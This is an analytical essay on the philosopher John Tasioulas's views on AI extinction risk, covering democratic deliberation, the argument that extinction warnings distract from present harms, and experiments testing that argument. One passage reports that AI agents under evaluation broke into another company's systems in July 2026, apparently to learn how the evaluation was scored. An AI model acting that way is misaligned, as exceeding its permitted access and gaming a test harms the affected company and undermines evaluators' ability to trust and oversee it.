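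The dispute over Uber, the ride-hailing company, was an early success. Voters split into two groups, with about twice as many against Uber as in favour. As each side tried to attract support from the other, they converged on seven proposals with nearly universal approval, including registration of private passenger vehicles. The government then adopted similar rules.

In the Sunday Times article, Tasioulas and Shadbolt wrote that 80 per cent of the Taiwanese discussions had led to government action. The figure comes from vTaiwan's own website, which in August 2018 claimed "decisive government action" in 80 per cent of 26 cases, or about 21. *vTaiwan shows how democracy can be helped by technology* gives a similar count of 20 out of just over 26. The figure in the article roughly matches its source, but it was almost five years old by then, and government action does not always mean a law.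 For example, about 450 citizens helped break a deadlock over online alcohol sales in 2016, and officials put their recommendations into a draft bill. A new administration then withdrew all pending bills, and this one never passed.

Noveck reports in *Was vTaiwan such a big flop, after all?* that Jason Hsu, a former legislator who helped create vTaiwan, said officials had not used it for any major decision since 2018. Governments had no duty to follow its recommendations, and Hsu said legislators did not take it seriously. Plurality's *The Life of a Digital Democracy* adds that the pandemic interrupted face-to-face meetings and that the work relied heavily on volunteers. Noveck found a similar problem in Madrid, where residents had submitted 28,000 proposals on a city platform since 2015 and only one became policy.

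Taiwan has a larger government platform called Join, which had nearly five million users by 2018. Participating agencies must respond point by point to any petition with more than 5,000 signatures, but they need not accept it. Taiwan's experience supports the claim that ordinary people can agree on a technical and divisive subject. It gives much less support to the idea that such agreement controls what governments do, and controlling AI would also mean overruling some of the world's richest companies.

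Democratic control could also produce a result that Tasioulas dislikes. Informed citizens might prioritize the risk of catastrophe, and by his own principles they would be entitled to. He could still argue that they were mistaken, but he could not dismiss their priority as the work of technocrats. He seems to accept that the public should decide such matters. In the Blog of the APA's *Interview with John Tasioulas* in November 2022, he hoped that democratic publics would address AI together with "the other existential challenges confronting humanity", such as climate change and nuclear proliferation. The word "other" implies that AI is one of these challenges, though the interviewer had just called the stakes existential.

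Opinion polls cannot settle what an informed public would choose, because respondents usually answer without studying or debating the question. Tasioulas's 2022 essay cites a poll in which 51 per cent of Europeans favoured replacing at least some of their parliamentarians with AI. He took the result as a sign of disillusionment with democracy rather than a reason to adopt the idea. That is a fair reading, but to be consistent he would have to be equally cautious about a poll in which people ranked job losses above extinction.

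Tasioulas gave China's presence at Bletchley such weight because even a well-run democracy could not control AI alone. He told the Greek Herald that compliance with global rules would be harder to verify for AI than for nuclear technology, and that the West had lost much of its moral authority on international law because of the Iraq War. He took hope from John F. Kennedy, who agreed a nuclear test ban with the Soviet Union during the Cold War. But governments would negotiate a treaty of this kind, and China's does not answer to voters. For the gravest international dangers, then, Tasioulas is prepared to accept much less participation than he wants at home.

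### The Athens talk and other later remarks

Tasioulas returned to the subject after Bletchley but said little more about extinction itself. No recording seems to be available of the Oxford panel he joined later that November, so his next clear remark is from September 2024, in LiFO's Greek interview *Με ανησυχεί που οι νέοι χάνουν την πίστη τους στη δημοκρατία* (2024) ("It worries me that young people are losing their faith in democracy"). A caption attributes to him the view that doom-mongering and ulterior motives can distract from a new technology's most important opportunities and most pressing challenges. This is milder than his earlier complaint about the industry, since he now said only that doom-mongering can distract.

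In the Athens talk he described three threats, and human extinction through loss of control was not among them. He feared that people would lose sight of what distinguishes them from machines, redefine their problems to suit what AI can solve, and value efficient results over how they reach them. His remedy was again democracy, with AI tools that inform citizens, moderate their debates and identify points of agreement. vTaiwan's volunteers have since looked into using AI this way. According to People Powered's *vTaiwan's hybrid approach to digital deliberation with AI*, they see a risk that AI will distort what participants meant unless someone checks its output.

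He also told the audience that an AI system optimises for a goal programmed into it. The argument for extinction risk starts from nearly the opposite claim, that developers cannot be sure what goals a system has. Tasioulas was contrasting machines with people, who can choose their own goals, and he did not consider what would happen if a machine acquired goals that nobody chose.

The talk contains one warning about the end of humanity. Some people in Silicon Valley, known as transhumanists, hope to transcend human nature by becoming cyborgs or living in virtual reality. Tasioulas, who believes with Aristotle that a good life consists in exercising human capacities, called this path "species suicide". If everyone took it and there was no way back, he would presumably consider the result an existential catastrophe, though many transhumanists would call it humanity's greatest success.

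## Do extinction warnings crowd out present harms?

According to the distraction argument, focusing on speculative catastrophe takes attention and resources away from present harms. Tasioulas has made this argument, but not in either of his two main interventions of 2023. He called the existential-risk framing "unduly restrictive", implying that it left out important things, but this doesn't show that anyone neglected them because of it.

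Tasioulas made the argument most clearly in 2019, in *First Steps Towards an Ethics of Robots and Artificial Intelligence*, where he described a "persistent danger" that remote possibilities would distract people from "pressing concerns in the here and now". He thought that general AI lay in the very remote future at best, and he was as wary of utopian speculation as of dystopian speculation. The paper was mostly about nearer problems, yet it was supported by a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a funder concerned with existential risk that later organised the pause letter. The grant is a small counterexample to the idea that funding work on one set of worries takes money away from the other.

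Several of his Oxford colleagues were blunter in 2023. Carissa Véliz told the Science Media Centre that the emphasis on existential threat drew attention away from issues such as "the erosion or demise of democracy", which she thought the heads of certain companies did not want to face. After the Bletchley summit, Lulu Shi, a lecturer in education, told the University of Oxford that talk of extinction was dangerous because it distracted from surveillance and other harms to marginalised groups. Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute complained that governments were in effect ignoring a decade of research on present harms and how to reduce them. He said frontier AI should not be "an excuse" for not regulating systems already in use.

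Mittelstadt thought the summit's organisers had defined safety narrowly, around long-term existential risks, cybersecurity and terrorism, while Tasioulas thought the summit's declaration had stretched the term. If Tasioulas was right, the declaration counts against the argument that extinction warnings distract from present harms, because governments had heard such warnings for months and still put human rights and development into the text.

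### The argument in steps

The distraction argument needs four claims:

1. The public, politicians and funders have limited attention and money for the dangers of AI.
2. Warnings of extinction take a large share of both.
3. Present harms therefore get less than they otherwise would.
4. That loss is greater than whatever the warnings achieve.

All of these questions except the last are empirical. Whether the loss is worth it depends partly on facts, such as how likely a catastrophe is, and partly on how much weight a person gives to preventing one.

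Critics have mostly made the distraction argument in newspapers and interviews. In *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set out to reconstruct and assess it because scholars had given such scepticism little rigorous treatment. They associate it with Timnit Gebru and Melanie Mitchell, two researchers critical of AI hype, and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, among others. Clegg's inclusion complicates the view that extinction talk is simply an industry ploy, because a company that would rather avoid strict rules for its most capable models can use the distraction argument too.

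*AI and the falling sky*, published in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* in 2024, is one academic version of this argument. The subjects it lists as neglected include the fair sharing of AI's risks and benefits, as well as existential risks unrelated to AI. The paper still ends by recommending that people take existential risk seriously alongside these concerns.

The crowding-out argument's weak point is its inference that present harms lose attention because extinction gets a large share of it. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, pointed out that this follows only if the total amount of attention is fixed. Suppose newspapers print 100 articles a month on the dangers of AI, 20 about extinction and 80 about present harms. If extinction coverage rises to 60 articles and the total stays the same, coverage of present harms halves to 40. But if the alarm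 also makes editors more interested in AI, so that the total rises to 150, present harms get 90. Their share has fallen from 80 to 60 per cent, which a critic might well call crowding out, but readers see more about present harms than before.

### What happened when researchers tested it

In the largest test, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), the Zurich political scientists Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Some participants read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI's existential risks. Others read five about its immediate risks or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in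 subject but not in tone. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how much it would matter.

Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the headlines distracted people from present harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses, they should have lowered the ratings for those harms. The table shows the effect on those ratings.

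| Rating of present harms | First experiment to measure it | Repeat in June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12, not significant after correction |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36, not significant after correction | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact if they happened (1 to 10) | −0.42, borderline after correction | +0.11, not significant |

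The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests, a few will look significant by chance. Only the fall of 0.42 resembles distraction, and it disappeared in the larger repeat. In the June experiment, whichever headlines they had read, participants thought that AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and that present harms were more likely. So extinction did not already dominate public opinion about AI.

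Participants rated the impact of existential and immediate risks about equally, which is odd if they were imagining the end of humanity. Perhaps the scale's maximum of 10 kept them from rating existential risks higher, or perhaps many of them did not picture extinction concretely. Either way, the ratings look like quick judgements.

A more serious limitation is that the ratings don't make people choose between concerns. Someone can give both bias and extinction a nine, whereas a legislature has limited time and a foundation has limited money. Participants also read only five headlines, far fewer than people see over months of news. Hoes was suitably careful when she told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, went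 further and treated the experiments as proof that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". The experiments show that the claim is probably untrue of people's opinions after they read the news, but they can't show whether the warnings affect budgets or bills.

Häggström reports two earlier tests with similar results. Friedrich found in an experiment that people who first read about AI safety concerns became more supportive of tackling problems in AI ethics. Grunewald found that several measures of attention and resources for AI ethics rose substantially during the rest of 2023, after that spring's open letters. This finding bears more directly on the question about resources, but GPT-4 came out that same spring and would have increased interest in every aspect of AI. The rise also doesn't rule out that present harms would have gained even more without the warnings.

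There is good evidence that the British government has neglected AI's present harms, but it does little to show that extinction warnings were the cause. In 2025, the government's AI Security Institute ruled out a focus on bias. In September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) described the law on AI as "patchy and confused", with many regulators and no single body to coordinate them. The committee, made up of members of both houses of Parliament, had heard about systems that profile prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect ethnic minorities, and others that flag workers for discipline without reasonable cause. It credited the government with important steps on some risks, especially to national security, but described the government's main interest as economic growth. That interest could have led a minister to neglect bias without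 ever having heard of extinction risk.

### Whether the loss would be worth it

Even if the warnings do crowd out some work on present harms, they would be justified if they helped to prevent a reasonably likely catastrophe. Häggström, a mathematician who sides with the x-risk community, therefore thinks the critics must address whether the danger is real. Meredith Whittaker, whom he quotes, called it a "ghost story". If she is right, the money should go elsewhere, but silencing the people working on the danger would be reckless if it is real.

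Häggström complained that AI ethicists rarely explain where the argument for extinction risk fails. He had expected to find each side telling the other to be quiet, but nearly all the demands he found came from the ethicists. He speculated about why they dismiss the danger, suggesting for instance that people who see every social problem as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups may struggle with a threat that would kill both. He admitted that this was the most speculative part of his essay. This speculation is no better as an argument than Tasioulas and Shadbolt's remark that experts are prone to doom-mongering, because people can have bad motives for a correct belief.

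Häggström's complaint about missing reasons is only partly fair to Tasioulas. In the 2019 paper, Tasioulas asked why anyone should assume that a superintelligent machine would have harmful goals, since superhuman abilities ought to include the ability to reason about morality and conform to it. Häggström replies, with an argument he first made in response to two other philosophers, that this confuses facts with values. A machine might understand everything people believe about killing and still not share their objection to it.

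Tasioulas had written that human morality suits the possibilities and limits of human life, so a machine without a human nature might give it little weight. But even if the machines were just, benevolent and far wiser than people, he thought, being ruled by them would seriously undermine human freedom, including the freedom of communities to govern themselves. So by his own principles, losing control of AI would be a grave loss even if nobody died. That gives him more reason than most critics to want research on how to prevent it.

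### Tasioulas and the x-risk community compared

The biggest disagreement is about how likely an AI catastrophe is. Toby Ord estimated in *The Precipice* (2020) that AI had a one in ten chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century. Tasioulas has never published a figure, but in 2019 and 2022 he treated AGI as too remote to deserve much attention. Stuart Russell's position depends less on dates, because he argues that when to start worrying about a danger depends on how long it takes to prepare as well as how far off it is.

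Ord and Tasioulas differ less than one might expect about what is at stake. Ord cares about the present generation and the enormous number of people who might live later. Tasioulas writes mostly about dignity, work, justice and self-government among people alive now or soon. But the case for preventing extinction does not depend on concern for distant generations. Häggström has lost his enthusiasm for appealing to that concern in public debate, because it is simpler to tell people that they and their families might die. A world in which people survived but could never again govern themselves would alarm both Ord and Tasioulas.

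Tasioulas told the University of Oxford that technical facts should be left to experts and moral judgements to an informed public. The Center for AI Safety's extinction statement goes beyond technical facts to make a moral judgement. How likely AI is to escape human control is a technical question, on which scientists have some claim to be heard. Whether preventing it should be "a global priority" is a judgement about what matters most, on which a Turing Award gives no one special authority. But scientists have as much right as anyone else to express an opinion on priorities, and the signatories did not ask for the power to impose theirs.

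The two sides also wanted to regulate AI at different stages. Within each country, Tasioulas and Shadbolt preferred to apply existing law to the harm an AI system does in use. The signatories of the pause letter, including Russell, wanted controls on training the most capable models, before those models could do any damage. Robert Trager thought one of the summit's achievements was that governments had recognised the need to monitor AI's development as well as its deployment.

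In practice the two camps want many of the same things. Both oppose releasing AI without proper safety tests, think competition pushes companies and states to take risks, and want global rules that include China. Tasioulas hoped for "minimal safeguards to prevent the worst kind of horrors", which most members of the x-risk community could also endorse.

Seth Lazar, a philosopher, and Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan, both computer scientists, are closer to Tasioulas than any of the others. Unlike him, they published a direct reply to the extinction statement (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan 2023). They accepted that recent advances might have raised the probability of AI wiping out humanity, but denied that preventing this was a global priority, because a priority has to be urgent as well as important. They expected a "rogue human" with AI's help to do whatever a rogue AI might do, but much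 sooner. They also feared that company heads who had signed the statement would use regulation to entrench their own power.

They offered the signatories a dilemma. If existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the companies should shut down their data centres at once. If the danger depended on another scientific advance that nobody could foresee, more urgent harms should come first. But the danger might be five or ten years away, with no agreed date, and preparing for it might take about as long. Many signatories probably believed something like this, so it made sense for them to start preparing without closing every data centre.

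Lazar and colleagues' positive proposals are harder to fault. They wanted institutions that would reduce present harms and be ready for new ones, and they asked whether a democratic majority anywhere wanted superintelligent systems. Tasioulas has long held that the public should decide the kind of AI that companies build, but Lazar and colleagues made it clearer that the public might not want them to build any.

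### Is the danger still speculative?

When Tasioulas called existential risk "highly speculative", probably in 2023, he could point out that nobody had seen an AI system pursue a dangerous goal of its own outside a contrived test. That is no longer true. According to the testing organisation METR, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into another company's systems in July 2026, apparently to find out how the evaluation was scored.

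Human extinction is still speculative in the sense that it has not happened and nobody can calculate its probability. A break-in at a technology company is very far from human extinction. But AI systems have now been observed acting on goals nobody gave them. In 2019 Tasioulas asked that the ethics of AI follow "a realistic appreciation of the existing and foreseeable future capacities" of the technology. By that standard, loss of control is now among the subjects he thought deserved attention.

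### The critics' case in 2026

Critics have kept making the distraction argument since the break-in, partly because company heads have become louder. In September 2026 several of them called for a pause in AI development. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, replied that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption encourages people to ignore data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, called extinction a story that the industry had imposed. That account of the idea's origin is doubtful, because Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, the best-known book on the danger, in 2014, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

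Other groups that campaign on present harms no longer want to choose between addressing those harms and preventing future ones. Evan Greer, the director of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group that opposes AI surveillance, said in *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026) that nobody should trust the companies to regulate themselves, but that people should believe them about the danger. She wanted strict rules that would hold companies accountable for harm already done and prevent future harm. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, took a similar position in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025). It said it took long-term risks seriously and objected only to the outsized attention that AGI and superintelligence receive when highly capable models already need governing.

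Mittelstadt has also moved on from the complaint he made after Bletchley. In *AI's existential crisis*, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026) argued in October that people who help pay for AI should not settle for the prospect of growth from companies that themselves warn of existential risk. This argument is compatible with the warnings being true, since people would then have even more reason to ask what they are getting in return.

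Sandra Wachter, who like Mittelstadt works at the Oxford Internet Institute, had described what the public contributes to AI in a Computer Weekly article, *The public deserves socially beneficial technology in return for its AI investment*. She lists contributions including tax breaks, public money and privileged access to land, water, electricity and data, and counts weaker laws on privacy, labour and discrimination as a further subsidy. In Ireland, she wrote, demand for electricity and water already exceeds supply, and residents face higher prices. She wants governments to make companies predict measurable benefits for public happiness before they receive support, and then hold them to those predictions. *Rethinking EU AI policy* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues, 2026) developed the proposal for the European Union. Tasioulas would probably welcome the accountability, but he might ask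 for a measure other than happiness, since he objects to putting a happiness drug in the water supply.

Wachter blames the weakening of these laws on the pursuit of growth and the belief that countries must win "the AI race". She does not mention fear of extinction as a cause, and the people who fear extinction most have been trying to stop that race since the pause letter.
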